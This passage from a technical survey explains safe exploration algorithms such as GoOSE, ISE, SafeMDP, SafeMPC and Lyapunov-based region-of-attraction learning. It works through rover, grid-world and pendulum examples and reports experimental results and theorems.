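Turchetta and colleagues first combined GoOSE with GP-UCB and compared it with SafeOpt and StageOpt on random functions drawn from a GP. They used 40 functions of one variable, with 200 decisions each, and 10 functions of two variables on a 25 × 25 grid. They measured the average regret over all trials, including those made only to learn about safety. GoOSE's regret fell faster than SafeOpt's and StageOpt's. Its advantage was greater with two variables, where more of the boundary is irrelevant to the optimum.

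These tests favour GoOSE because the same function served as objective and constraint. A decision close to the safety threshold therefore had a low value, and every measurement there added to the regret. When safety and performance are separate functions, a decision close to the threshold may have a high value.

Turchetta and colleagues next tested GoOSE on 800 generated grid worlds, with sides of 20 to 90 tiles, in which an agent had to get from a start to a goal without making an unsafe move. They compared it with SMDP, an earlier algorithm that explores everything it safely can, regardless of the goal. SMDP needed about 2.5 times as many measurements as GoOSE to find its first path.

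They then simulated a rover on maps of real Martian terrain, using 64 pairs of start and goal at 16 locations. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the constraint allowed only 25. To help fit the model beforehand, they used a thousand noisy height measurements per map, which could in reality come from satellite images. The table also includes SEO, a competing method that aims to keep the cost of the journey low. All figures are percentages of SMDP's result.

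| | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements before the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the route travelled while exploring | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per step | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE needed the fewest measurements, but its exploration route had about 18 times the cost of SEO's, because it picks the most informative place to measure even if the rover has to cross the map. For a real rover, driving may well use more resources than measuring a slope, and SEO would then be the better choice if its computing time is acceptable. However, SEO isn't guaranteed to find a path when one exists. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that GoOSE could give lower priority to places far from the rover, but they did not test this.

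All these experiments set the bounds at three standard deviations and used the GP's lower bounds instead of a Lipschitz constant, so the theorem about GoOSE doesn't cover them.

### Why the worst case stays the same

That theorem guarantees safety with high probability and limits the number of safety measurements. The limit has the same form as SafeOpt's, with the number of reachable decisions as a factor, so the theorem does not show that GoOSE needs fewer measurements. One reason is that the theorem holds for any ranking of the uncertified decisions, including one that ranks them all equally, in which case GoOSE explores in every direction. The theorem also makes no assumption about which targets the optimizer will propose, so the limit has to cover an optimizer that proposes every decision.

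Some goals require full exploration. If the aim is to learn f accurately wherever it is safe to measure, every reachable decision eventually becomes a target. The same can happen in optimization when high values are plausible everywhere under the model, because each region remains a candidate until GoOSE certifies it as safe or shows that it can't be certified.

An unreachable target can also take many measurements, because GoOSE rejects a target only when no chain of optimistic certifications leads to it any longer. If a rover's goal lies behind a long ridge that is too steep everywhere, the rover has to rule out a gap along the whole ridge before GoOSE rejects the goal. This may take nearly as many measurements as exploring the entire safe area on the rover's side of the ridge.

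The optimizer keeps its guarantees, provided its proposals depend only on the data. Turchetta and colleagues prove that the optimizer eventually tries the same decisions as it would if it had started with a suitable safe set. With GP-UCB, for example, the average regret still goes to zero when γ grows slowly enough, because the safety measurements add only a finite number of trials.

*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) improves the limit on the number of measurements in a different way. Its algorithm, SageMPC, steers vehicles through unknown terrain towards a goal defined by a known loss function. It compares the best location in the certified safe set with the best one in the optimistic safe set, and stops exploring as soon as the certified one is at least as good. SageMPC needs at most C₁β²γ/ε² measurements. This limit has no term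 for the number of decisions, so the terrain doesn't need to be divided into a grid.

As with the additive limit for SafeOpt given earlier, each measured interval only has to be at least ε wide, and the place measured doesn't have to be the most uncertain one. A car can therefore measure at any convenient place on the way to its goal where the interval is still that wide, without losing the guarantee. The limit is the same for reaching one goal as for exploring everything, so stopping early again helps in practice but doesn't improve the limit.

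### Measuring what reveals most about safety

GoOSE still uses interval widths to choose among the certified decisions that could help. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, calculate directly how much a measurement would reveal about the safety of another decision. Their algorithm is called ISE. If p is the model's probability that decision z is unsafe, the uncertainty about its safety is the entropy

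H(z) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The entropy is highest, at 0.69, when z is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and falls to 0.11 when the estimate at z is two standard deviations above the threshold.

For each certified decision x and any other decision z, ISE calculates how much a measurement at x would reduce H(z), averaged over the measurement's possible results. Approximating the entropy gives this average a closed form. ISE then measures at the x from the pair with the largest average reduction. It doesn't need a Lipschitz constant or a set of expanders. It also doesn't need a grid, because it can search continuous settings for the best pair, although this search has twice as many variables as there are parameters.

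The calculation accounts for noise. Suppose the estimate at z lies exactly on the threshold, the model's variance at x is 0.5, and the values at x and z have a correlation of 0.8. If the noise variance at x is 0.1, a measurement there reduces the entropy at z by 0.21 on average. If the noise variance is 1, the reduction is only 0.07. SafeOpt's rule would give both measurements the same priority.

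Bottero and colleagues compared ISE with StageOpt's expansion stage on 100 random functions of two variables. ISE certified at least as much of the domain as StageOpt did with any of the Lipschitz constants they tried. It did about as well as Berkenkamp and colleagues' version of expanders, which doesn't use a Lipschitz constant. On problems with nine and ten parameters and uneven noise, ISE found better decisions than both other methods. It searched along one randomly chosen line at a time on these problems to keep the calculation manageable. The bounds were two standard deviations wide in all the experiments, so the guarantee for whole runs doesn't apply.

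The theory for ISE was at first weaker than SafeOpt's. The 2022 theorem shows that if the certified safe set stops growing, the uncertainty inside it eventually vanishes, but not that ISE certifies everything within reach. Bottero and colleagues prove the stronger result in their 2024 paper, but only for a finite set of decisions. The limit on the number of trials is again proportional to the number of safe decisions.

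ISE chooses its measurements more carefully than SafeOpt, but it ignores f, so it too can waste trials expanding in useless directions. The 2024 version, described earlier, combines ISE with max-value entropy search. Bottero and colleagues note that finding the optimum often doesn't require learning the whole reachable set, but the expansion score still ignores f. This version did about as well as SafeOpt on random functions and a simulated pendulum, and better when the noise was uneven.

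*Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, 2024) combines the information-based approach with targets. The targets are all decisions, certified or not, that could still be both safe and better than the best certified one. The paper's algorithm, ITL, measures the certified decision that gives the most information about the values at these targets. In the example with the integers, 5 is a target and −3 is not, so a measurement at −2 is worth making only if it gives information about the value at 5 or another target.

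Experiments compared ITL with SafeOpt and ISE on a one-dimensional problem, a two-dimensional problem and the tuning of a quadcopter's controller. ITL matched or beat the best of the other methods on all three. ISE did badly on the two-dimensional problem because it kept expanding the safe region without regard to the objective. GoOSE's way of ranking decisions failed on the one-dimensional problem and on the quadcopter, so its large savings on grid worlds and Martian terrain don't carry over to every task.

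ITL doesn't always avoid full expansion either. Measurements inside the safe region usually leave some uncertainty about decisions just outside it, however many ITL takes. It can't try those decisions, so it often can't rule out that they are safe and have high values. They remain targets all around the safe region, so ITL expands fairly evenly in all directions, as SafeOpt does.

Hübotter and colleagues therefore tried a version that weights each target by its probability of being the best safe decision. This version concentrates on regions where the objective is probably high. It converged faster on the two-dimensional problem, where expansion was easy, but more slowly on the tasks where expansion was difficult.

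## Counting a state as safe only if the agent can return

SafeOpt can try a setting at one end of its range and then jump to the other. A rover can't, because it starts each move where the last one ended. A harmless action may still take it to a place it can leave only by a harmful one.

For example, take a map of 12 squares, with these heights in metres:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
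| **A** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **B** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **C** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The rover starts at A1 and moves one square up, down, left or right at a time. It can descend any distance, but it tips over if it climbs more than 1 metre in one move. Squares B2 and B3 form a crater. The rover can safely drive in and move back and forth on the crater floor, but every way out is a 2-metre climb. An algorithm that checked only whether the next move was harmful would let the rover enter and get stuck.

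If C3 were 2 metres high instead of 3, the rover could climb from B3 to C3 and from there to C2 or C4. Whether it should enter B2 therefore depends on the height of C3, although it can't reach C3 from B2 in one move.

### The requirement of a way home

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety as the ability to return. A Markov decision process consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of where each action leads. It is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy (a rule for choosing actions). Most exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, but a crashed helicopter can't get back to any earlier state.

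Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require the agent's own behaviour to preserve the way back. Suppose someone may recall the agent at a random time T, when it is in state S_T. An exploration policy is safe at level p if there is a return policy for which

P(the agent gets from S_T back to its starting state) ≥ p.

The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works.

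Simpler definitions of safety fail on small counterexamples. One would list the safe states and actions and forbid all others. But an action with a 1% risk of destroying the agent may be acceptable once, while repeating it 100 times destroys the agent with 63% probability. Another would require only that some way back exists. But if the agent knows that one of two paths leads home and the other is a trap, but not which is which, it can still take the trap.

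A third approach would be to plan with average probabilities. Suppose a crater wall is either always climbable or never climbable, with a probability of 50% each. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so a rover that kept trying would eventually get out. In reality, if the first attempt fails, every later attempt will fail too.

Deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases probably doesn't exist. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check. This condition uses average probabilities but subtracts a penalty for every uncertain move. If a move either always works or never works, and q is the probability that it works, the penalty is 2q(1 − q), or 0.18 when q is 0.9. The algorithm first finds the best return policy under these penalties, then finds the most informative exploration policy that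 keeps the probability of return above p.

A simulated rover explored 2 square kilometres of Martian terrain, divided into squares of 20 by 20 metres. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The table shows how much it learned about the terrain's heights in 15,000 steps, measured by the reduction in entropy.

| Required probability of return | Information gained |
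|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover without a requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used average probabilities without the penalties did just as badly, even with a required level of 0.98. The most informative run allowed up to a 30% chance of stranding the rover, which would be far too high for a real mission.

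### SafeMDP

In that work, the agent was uncertain where its actions would lead. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) assumes instead that the agent knows exactly where each action leads but not which states are safe. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, expands the safe set as SafeOpt does, but also requires that the agent have a way back. (GoOSE's tests on Martian terrain used SafeMDP as the baseline, under the name SMDP.) Because moves are deterministic, a return path that works once always works, so the algorithm can define safety by a set of states after all.

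SafeMDP keeps two sets. The first, Sₜ, contains the states that pass SafeOpt's Lipschitz test. The second, Ŝₜ, is the certified safe set, and a state s in Sₜ belongs to it only if

- the agent can reach s in one step from the previous certified safe set, Ŝₜ₋₁, and
- it can get from s back to Ŝₜ₋₁ by a path that stays inside Sₜ.

The algorithm finds the second group by working backwards from Ŝₜ₋₁. It adds every state in Sₜ that has an action leading into the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. Suppose the rover has certified the whole rim of the example map, including a ramp at C3. If only safe moves count, the first round adds B3 and the second adds B2. Without the ramp, the algorithm would add no states.

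SafeMDP then picks the expander with the widest interval, and the agent takes the shortest safe path there and makes a measurement. Such a path always exists because the agent can travel between any two certified states. The seed set must already have this property, but it can be a single state in which the agent can safely stay.

The reachable set also changes. In each step of the expansion, it may now add only states that are

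1. certifiable from measurements with accuracy ε,
2. one move away from the current set, and
3. connected back to the current set through certifiable states.

If R̄_ε(S₀) is the set at which this expansion stops, the theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that every state along the agent's path is safe and that, at some point within t* measurements,

R̄_ε(S₀) ⊆ Ŝₜ ⊆ R̄₀(S₀).

The agent therefore certifies everything it can reach and leave again, up to the accuracy ε. The limit t* has the same form as SafeOpt's. It counts measurements, not moves, so the rover may have to drive much further than t* squares.

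Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a Martian area of 120 by 70 metres, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. Safety depended on the height difference between neighbouring squares, so a move could be safe downhill but unsafe uphill. They compared SafeMDP with versions that each lacked one part, running each for 525 iterations or until it attempted an unsafe move.

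| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| No requirement of a way back | Soon got stuck |
| No safety threshold | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
| No expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part |

The safety threshold and the ability to return are therefore both necessary. The comparison covers only one map, and the theorem doesn't apply to it because the bounds had a fixed width.

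SafeMDP explores without regard to reward. On another piece of Martian terrain, *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) found that SafeMDP collected 34% of the reward of an agent that knew all the rewards and unsafe places beforehand. Exploring such maps has also become faster. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026), a new algorithm explored a 40-by-40 grid in 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for its baseline, and certified nearly three times as many states.

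A certified path may also become unsafe. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018) consider terrain whose safety changes over time. The safe area can shrink until the agent has no safe action left. Their algorithm plans for the worst case and tries to keep as many states safe as possible.

### Plans that end in a safe region

A car or a drone moves continuously, so an algorithm can't list all its states and work backwards through them. A model predictive controller instead plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one, and then plans again from the new state. To make this safe, it accepts only plans that end in a region where the agent can remain safely.

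Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, apply this to systems whose dynamics are partly unknown, so the controller can't predict exactly how the state will respond to its actions. The limits on states and actions are known. The user supplies a safe region and a backup controller that keeps the system inside it. For a car, the backup controller could drive slowly in the middle of the lane.

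SafeMPC models the unknown part of the dynamics with a Gaussian process (GP). For each step of a plan, it computes an ellipsoid that contains every state the system could be in under any plausible model. It accepts a plan of T steps only if all the ellipsoids stay within the limits and the last one lies entirely inside the safe region.

If SafeMPC finds no acceptable plan at the next step, it continues with the previous plan and switches to the backup controller when that plan ends. The system therefore always has a safe way to continue, and with probability at least 1 − δ it never violates a limit.

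The length of the plan matters. A short plan can't go far from the safe region, but in a long one the errors accumulate. If the model is wrong by at most w in each step, and the dynamics can multiply a difference between two states by L, then after H steps the real state may differ from the predicted one by as much as

w(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)).

With w = 0.01 and L = 1.5, this is 0.01 after one step, 0.08 after four and 1.13 after ten. Koller and colleagues reduce this growth by planning corrections in advance. They tested plans of one to five steps on a simulated pendulum that had to stay upright. Four-step plans gave the most information. With one step, the pendulum hardly left the safe region, and with five, the uncertainty at the end of the plan made the algorithm too cautious.

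### Which methods also guarantee full exploration

The SafeMPC theorem guarantees only safety, so a controller that never left the initial safe region would also satisfy it. Two later algorithms by Prajapat and colleagues also guarantee that the agent explores everything it safely can.

| Algorithm | What is unknown | What the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMPC (2018) | Part of the dynamics | Safety |
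| SageMPC without a goal (2024) | Which states are safe | Safety, and exploration of all places with a safe round trip |
| General exploration algorithm (2025) | The dynamics | Safety, and exploration of all safe policies connected to known ones |
| SageDynX (2025) | The dynamics | Safety, and a policy nearly as good as the best of these |

SageMPC, the algorithm for vehicles in unknown terrain, uses an exact model of the dynamics. A place counts as explorable if the agent can travel there from the safe region and back within a fixed time, without entering an unsafe state on the way. When there is no particular goal, SageMPC measures such places until the interval at each is narrower than ε. The agent must always have a certified path back but doesn't have to take it. It can plan a new trip from where it is after each measurement, which shortened exploration in simulations. In 40 runs across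 ten random environments, a simulated robot explored the largest possible area without a violation, although the bounds had a fixed width.

The guarantee of full exploration requires that the agent can get arbitrarily close to the edge of its certified region and still turn back. Prajapat and colleagues illustrate this with a pendulum that can rotate in only one direction and has an obstacle somewhere ahead of it. The pendulum has to approach the obstacle to detect where it begins, but once it is close enough to do so, it can no longer avoid a collision. Such a pendulum can stay safe only by leaving part of the safe region unexplored. Cars, wheeled robots and drones usually don't have this problem.

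*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) addresses a harder task, in which the agent doesn't know its own dynamics and so can't be sure of reaching the state it has chosen to measure. The paper's general exploration algorithm picks a policy that is safe and returns to the safe region under every plausible model of the dynamics, and that visits a very uncertain state under at least one of them.

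The agent learns something either way. If its real path stays close to the planned one, it gets near the uncertain state and collects data there. If the paths differ by more than the formula above allows for a small w, the model must have been wrong by more than w somewhere along the way, and the agent has collected data at that place. (The full argument adds the noise to w.) The number of such trips is limited, so the agent eventually learns the dynamics well enough to certify every safe policy it can reach by gradual changes from the ones it knows. It may miss policies that come within ε of a limit, and ε can't be made arbitrarily small if the system is noisy.

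SageDynX, the version that maximizes reward, learns the dynamics only as far as the task requires. It stops exploring once the best policy it can certify as safe is sure to earn nearly as much reward as any policy that could still turn out to be safe.

In return, SageMPC, SageDynX and the general exploration algorithm all require the user to supply a safe region in which the agent can travel from any point to any other, while SafeMPC only needs one in which the agent can stay. For example, a rover can sit on the crater floor forever without harm, so a user could declare the floor a safe region for SafeMPC. But the rover couldn't continue exploring from there, so a guarantee of full exploration would fail.

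### When an action has a random result

SafeMDP assumes that a rover told to drive north always ends up one square further north. On sand or ice it may slip. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* allows for this, provided that the agent knows the probability of each outcome. It certifies a new state only if three conditions hold:

- The state itself is safe.
- The agent can return from it to the certified safe set, whatever slips occur on the way.
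- When the agent tries to reach it, every possible outcome is a state that meets the first two conditions.

To check the second condition, let S be the certified safe set and I the set of all states that pass the threshold. The algorithm looks for states in I with an action for which

P(next state is in S) > 0 and P(next state is in I) = 1.

The algorithm adds these states to S and repeats the search to find states with longer ways back. A slip might still take the agent to a state in I that has no way back, so the algorithm removes all such states from I and starts again, until no such states remain. From any remaining state, the agent returns with probability 1, but there is no limit on how long this may take.

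The third condition can rule out a lot. Suppose the rover on the 12-square map sometimes slips diagonally. If it drives from A1 towards A2 or B1, it may land in B2, on the crater floor. It therefore can't leave its starting square, although it could drive around the whole rim if its moves were exact.

The simulations used a ground robot that had to reach a goal without entering a dangerous area. In the grid version, each move went to the intended square with 35% probability and otherwise to one of the two squares diagonally beside it. The baseline was a version of GoOSE that ignored the randomness when certifying states but could replan after a slip. In a third test, a simulated robot arm had to push past objects of unknown weight without tipping any too far.

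| Test | Algorithm | Reached the goal safely | Violated the safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 runs | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| | Baseline | 35% | 65% |
| Continuous terrain, 425 runs | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| | Baseline | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| Robot arm, 55 runs | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 76.4% to 81.8% | 0% to 3.6% |
| | Baseline | 36.4% | 50.9% |

The two figures for the arm come from different assumptions about the noise. The higher noise assumption prevented all violations, but the arm reached its goal less often.

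Only the grid version of the algorithm requires that the robot be able to return. The versions for continuous terrain and for the arm drop this condition because it would be too hard to compute, so the robot can get stuck. In about 23% of the runs on continuous terrain, it neither reached the goal nor violated the limit. A variant that narrowed its confidence bounds whenever it ran out of places to measure reached the goal in 88.5% of runs, but its violation rate rose to 9.9%. The robot also had accurate information about the noise in the ground tests, which a real rover on unfamiliar sand would not have.

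### Optima without a way back, and recovery actions

If the best soil sample on the map lies in the crater, the rover will never collect it, even though the sample is in a safe place and the drive there is safe. SafeOpt doesn't have this kind of unreachable optimum. More measurements can't help if there really is no way out of the crater. The same applies to a goal whose return trip takes longer than the planning horizon, although a longer horizon could solve that problem.

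Sometimes a way back exists but the agent can't certify it. If the rover can measure the ramp at C3 from the rim, it will eventually learn that the crater is safe to enter. If the ramp were visible only from the crater floor, the rover would stay out because it couldn't certify the way back before entering.

A known recovery action can remove the obstacle. If the rover has a winch that can pull it from the crater floor back to the rim, it can return from both crater squares, and it may enter once it has certified that they are safe in themselves. If such an action worked in every state, the whole environment would be ergodic, and Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement would rule out nothing. The safety threshold would still apply, because a winch can't help a rover that has already tipped over.

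Most recovery actions work only in some states. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of a novice learning to fly a model helicopter, who at first stays low enough to land safely by switching off the motor. Switching it off higher up would cause a crash, so the pilot can go higher only after learning another way to land. SafeMPC's backup controller also works only inside its safe region, and a larger region would let the system travel further. GoSafe takes more risk by starting policies that it hasn't certified and relying on recovery to interrupt them in time.

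The agent has to know beforehand where its recovery action works, because testing it in a state where it fails could cause the accident it is meant to prevent. For a controller that balances a pole or steadies a drone, engineers usually use a Lyapunov function to find the states from which it reliably brings the system back.

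## Lyapunov functions and a growing region of attraction

A Lyapunov function assigns each state of a controlled system a number that behaves like energy. The number is zero at the target. Everywhere else it is positive and falls with each step under the controller. For a pole that should balance upright, the state is the pole's angle and how fast it is turning, and the target is upright and at rest. If engineers can show that the number falls from every state in a suitable region around the target, they know, without tracing any path to its end, that the controller brings the pole back from anywhere in that region.

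### Why a decrease at every step is enough

Let the target be x = 0, let f(x, u) be the state that follows when the controller takes action u in state x, and let π be the controller's policy. A candidate function v must be continuous, with v(0) = 0 and v(x) > 0 everywhere else. Its level set for a number c is

V(c) = all x with v(x) ≤ c.

A larger c gives a larger level set. Suppose that V(c) is bounded, that f and π are continuous, and that

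v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x) for every x in V(c) except the target.

The next state then also has a value below c, so the system never leaves V(c). It also approaches the target. The values along a path keep falling but can't drop below zero, so they approach a limit. If this limit were a positive number m, the path would stay among states with values between m and c. Over those states, the decrease per step has a positive minimum. Decreasing by at least that much at every step would eventually take the value below m, which is a contradiction. The limit is therefore zero, and only the target has the value zero.

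V(c) is thus a region of attraction, meaning that a system that starts in it stays in it and settles at the target. The test requires predicting only one step ahead, so errors in a model learned from data don't accumulate as they do in SafeMPC's longer plans.

A candidate Lyapunov function often comes from physics, such as the sum of kinetic and potential energy. Another candidate is the total future cost of following the policy, if every step spent away from the target has a positive cost. This total falls at each step by that step's cost.

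### A region that grows as the error shrinks

Suppose a model estimates that the next state is 0.5x, with an error of at most 0.2x², so it is accurate near the target at 0 and poor far from it. With v(x) = x², v falls whenever the next state is closer to 0 than x is. In the worst case, the error pushes the next state outwards, to a distance of 0.5|x| + 0.2x² from 0. This is less than |x| only if |x| is below 2.5, so the certified region ends there.

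If further data halve the error to 0.1x², the same calculation certifies every state with |x| below 5. The system can't have visited the states between 2.5 and 5 before they were certified, so measurements closer to the target must have reduced the error at those states too. Measurements can reduce the error at unvisited states only under assumptions about how regular the dynamics are.

Suppose the true next state is 0.5x + 0.05x|x|, which agrees with both models. The true region of attraction is then all states with |x| below 10. From 9 the system moves to 8.55, then to 7.93, and eventually to the target. From 10 it stays at 10, and from 11 it keeps moving away.

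| Distance from the target | Furthest next state, error 0.2x² | Furthest next state, error 0.1x² | True next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3.30 | 2.40 | 1.95 |
| 6 | 10.20 | 6.60 | 4.80 |
| 11 | 29.70 | 17.60 | 11.55 |

### Bounding the next value with a learned model

*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi et al., 2016) used this idea to learn the region of attraction of a fixed controller from experiments inside that region. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig et al., 2017) let the algorithm change the controller as well.

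The 2017 algorithm starts from a known but imperfect physical model and uses a GP to learn the model's errors. Together they give an estimate μ(x, u) of the next state and an uncertainty σ(x, u). With probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state is always within βσ(x, u) of the estimate. If L_v is the Lipschitz constant of v, it follows that

v(μ(x, u)) − L_vβσ(x, u) ≤ v(f(x, u)) ≤ v(μ(x, u)) + L_vβσ(x, u).

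The algorithm intersects these intervals over time, as SafeOpt does. Let U(x, u) be the upper end of the intersection. If the bounds hold and U(x, u) < v(x), the system is certain to move to a state where v is lower.

The choice of L_v can decide whether any state passes. In the example, v = x² has a slope of up to 20 for states within 10 of the target. At x = 2, the estimated next state is 1 and the error is at most 0.8, so the upper bound on v at the next state is 1 + 20 × 0.8 = 17. This is far above v(2) = 4, so the state fails. But the next state lies between 0.2 and 1.8, where the slope is at most 3.6. With this local slope, the bound is 1 + 3.6 × 0.8 = 3.88, which is below 4, so the state passes. Berkenkamp and colleagues also used local Lipschitz constants for v in their experiment, which speeds up exploration without weakening the guarantee.

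### A stricter test on a grid

A computer can't check the decrease at infinitely many states. The algorithm therefore checks a grid and demands a larger decrease at each grid point, so that the states in between are safe too:

U(x, π(x)) < v(x) − L_Δv τ, where L_Δv = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v.

Here τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, L_π limits how fast the policy's action changes with the state, and L_f limits how fast the next state changes with the state and the action. If we move from a grid point by τ, the action changes by at most L_πτ and the next state by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ. The value of the next state therefore changes by at most L_vL_f(1 + L_π)τ. The value of the current state changes by at most L_vτ, which accounts for the last term.

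If we consider only states within 2.5 of the target in the example with an error of 0.2x², v has a slope of at most 5, and the true next state changes at most 0.75 times as fast as the current one, including the effect of the policy. The required decrease is therefore (5 × 0.75 + 5)τ = 8.75τ. With grid points 0.02 apart, τ is 0.01 and the required decrease is 0.0875. If we use the exact worst case for U, all grid points from 0.38 to 2.46 pass, so the grid excludes only a narrow band of states at the outer edge. With points 0.2 apart, the required decrease is 0.875 and no point passes.

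Near the target, the test fails on any grid because v(x) is too small to fall by the required amount. The user must supply an initial policy known to be safe in a small region around the target. The algorithm accepts this region without the test and uses it as the seed set.

The 2016 experiment shows why engineers can't rely on the physical model alone. A simulated pendulum weighed 0.15 kg and couldn't recover once it leaned more than 30 degrees. Berkenkamp and colleagues designed its controller with a linear model that ignored friction and assumed a mass 0.05 kg too low. According to this model, the controller could recover from some states from which the simulated pendulum would have fallen over. After 100 measurements, the learning algorithm's certified region lay entirely inside the true region of attraction. The margin for the grid made the certified region conservative, and a finer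 grid would have enlarged it.

### Choosing a policy and exploring away from it

Whether a state passes the test depends on the action the policy takes there. The 2017 algorithm therefore searches the permitted policies for the one that gives the largest certified level set, which means the largest c for which every grid state in V(c) passes under that policy.

In the example, state 3 failed because the next state could be 3.3 away from the target. If another policy changes the estimated next state to 0.3x and the error stays at 0.2x², the worst case at 3 is 2.7. The certified region then grows from 2.5 to 3.5 without new data. The policy can't choose each state's action independently, though, because its actions must change gradually between nearby states.

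A system that always followed this policy would settle at the target and learn little more. The algorithm may therefore also try other actions. In a state x inside the certified level set V(c), it may take any action u for which

U(x, u) ≤ c.

The value is allowed to rise as long as the next state is still in V(c), because the policy can bring the system back from there. Suppose c is 6, so the certified region extends to 2.45, and the system is in state 1. The algorithm can take an action with an estimated result of 2 and an error of at most 0.3, because the next state is at most 2.3. This holds even though the value could rise from 1 to 5.29. The algorithm cannot take an action with an estimated result of 2.3 and the same error bound, because the system could end up at 2.6.

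The rule resembles SafeMDP's requirement that there be a way back, and here the policy provides it. The algorithm picks the permitted state-action pair with the widest interval for v(f(x, u)). It drives the system to that state, takes the action, and updates the GP with the result. Then it computes a new policy and a new level set.

### What the exploration theorem guarantees

If Sₙ is the set of permitted pairs after n measurements and S₀ is the initial set, Theorem 4 of the 2017 paper guarantees the following with probability at least 1 − δ:

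- The certified level set always lies inside the true region of attraction of the current policy.
- No permitted action takes the system out of that region.
- After a finite number of measurements, R̄_ε(S₀) ⊆ Sₙ ⊆ R̄₀(S₀).

The limit on the number of measurements has the same form as SafeOpt's, with pairs of state and action in place of decisions.

The benchmark R̄_ε(S₀) describes what an ideal learner could certify if it knew v(f(x, u)) to within ε for every state-action pair (x, u) in its safe set and always found the best permitted policy. The learner uses Lipschitz constants to find further pairs that pass the decrease test, computes the largest level set they support, and adds all the pairs it can show to lead back into that set. It repeats these steps until nothing changes.

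The ideal learner uses the same Lyapunov function as the algorithm, so the theorem does not guarantee that the algorithm will find additional states that a different function could certify. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore describe the result as the largest region possible "for a given Lyapunov function".

The benchmark also depends on the grid. In the example, suppose the test must cover all states within 10 of the target, with grid points 0.2 apart. The slope of v is then at most 20 and L_f is 1.5, so the required decrease is 5. Even if we knew the dynamics exactly, no grid point beyond 9.4 would pass, although the true region extends to 10.

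The theorem also assumes that the algorithm can drive the system to any state it wants to measure. This is often unrealistic. A car can't be travelling at 50 km/h one metre after a standing start, even if that combination of position and speed would be safe. The 2016 paper suggests measuring only states that the system can safely reach. The safety guarantee still holds, but the region may stop growing early if the most useful measurements are unavailable.

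"Safe" in this theorem means only that the system returns to its target. A robot could hit a wall on the way back without leaving the region of attraction. To rule this out, the user would have to add constraints or keep the level set clear of the wall.

### The practical algorithm on a simulated pendulum

Nobody can run the algorithm in the theorem exactly, because the best policy in each round is too hard to compute. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore tested a simpler version. It adjusts a neural network policy by gradient descent to lower the expected future cost plus a penalty for failing the decrease test. It then computes the largest level set it can certify for the new policy. If the region has shrunk, the algorithm can go back to the previous policy.

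This version no longer guarantees full exploration. Gradient descent may miss the policy with the largest region, and the choice of policy now also depends on performance. The algorithm also tries only actions close to those of the current policy, since others are unlikely to enlarge the region. The safety argument still applies, because the algorithm collects data only inside a level set that has passed the test.

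The simulated pendulum's motor was too weak to lift it back once it leaned past a certain angle. As before, the physical model ignored friction and assumed too low a mass, so the initial policy pushed too weakly and was safe only in a small region. The algorithm used the estimated future cost as its Lyapunov function. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger and still lay inside the new policy's true region of attraction. The pendulum never fell over during learning, and the final policy controlled it far better than the initial one. The confidence bounds had a fixed width of β = 2, so the guarantee for the whole run doesn't apply.

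With points 0.02 apart from −2.5 to 2.5 for each state variable, the grid would have about 63,000 points for two variables and 4 billion for four. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore suggest using a finer grid only where the test requires it.

### Safe states that the wrong function can't certify

Some Lyapunov functions leave safe states uncertified however much data the algorithm collects. Suppose each step of a system turns the state (a, b) into (0.5a + b, 0.5b). The system settles at the target (0, 0) from every starting state, because b keeps halving and a then shrinks as well. But the natural candidate v = a² + b² certifies nothing. From (0, 1), the next state is (1, 0.5), and the value rises from 1 to 1.25. The value also rises by 25% from (0, 0.1) and (0, 0.001), so every level set contains states from which it rises. The candidate v = a² + 4b² falls from every state except the target,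 so it certifies them all.

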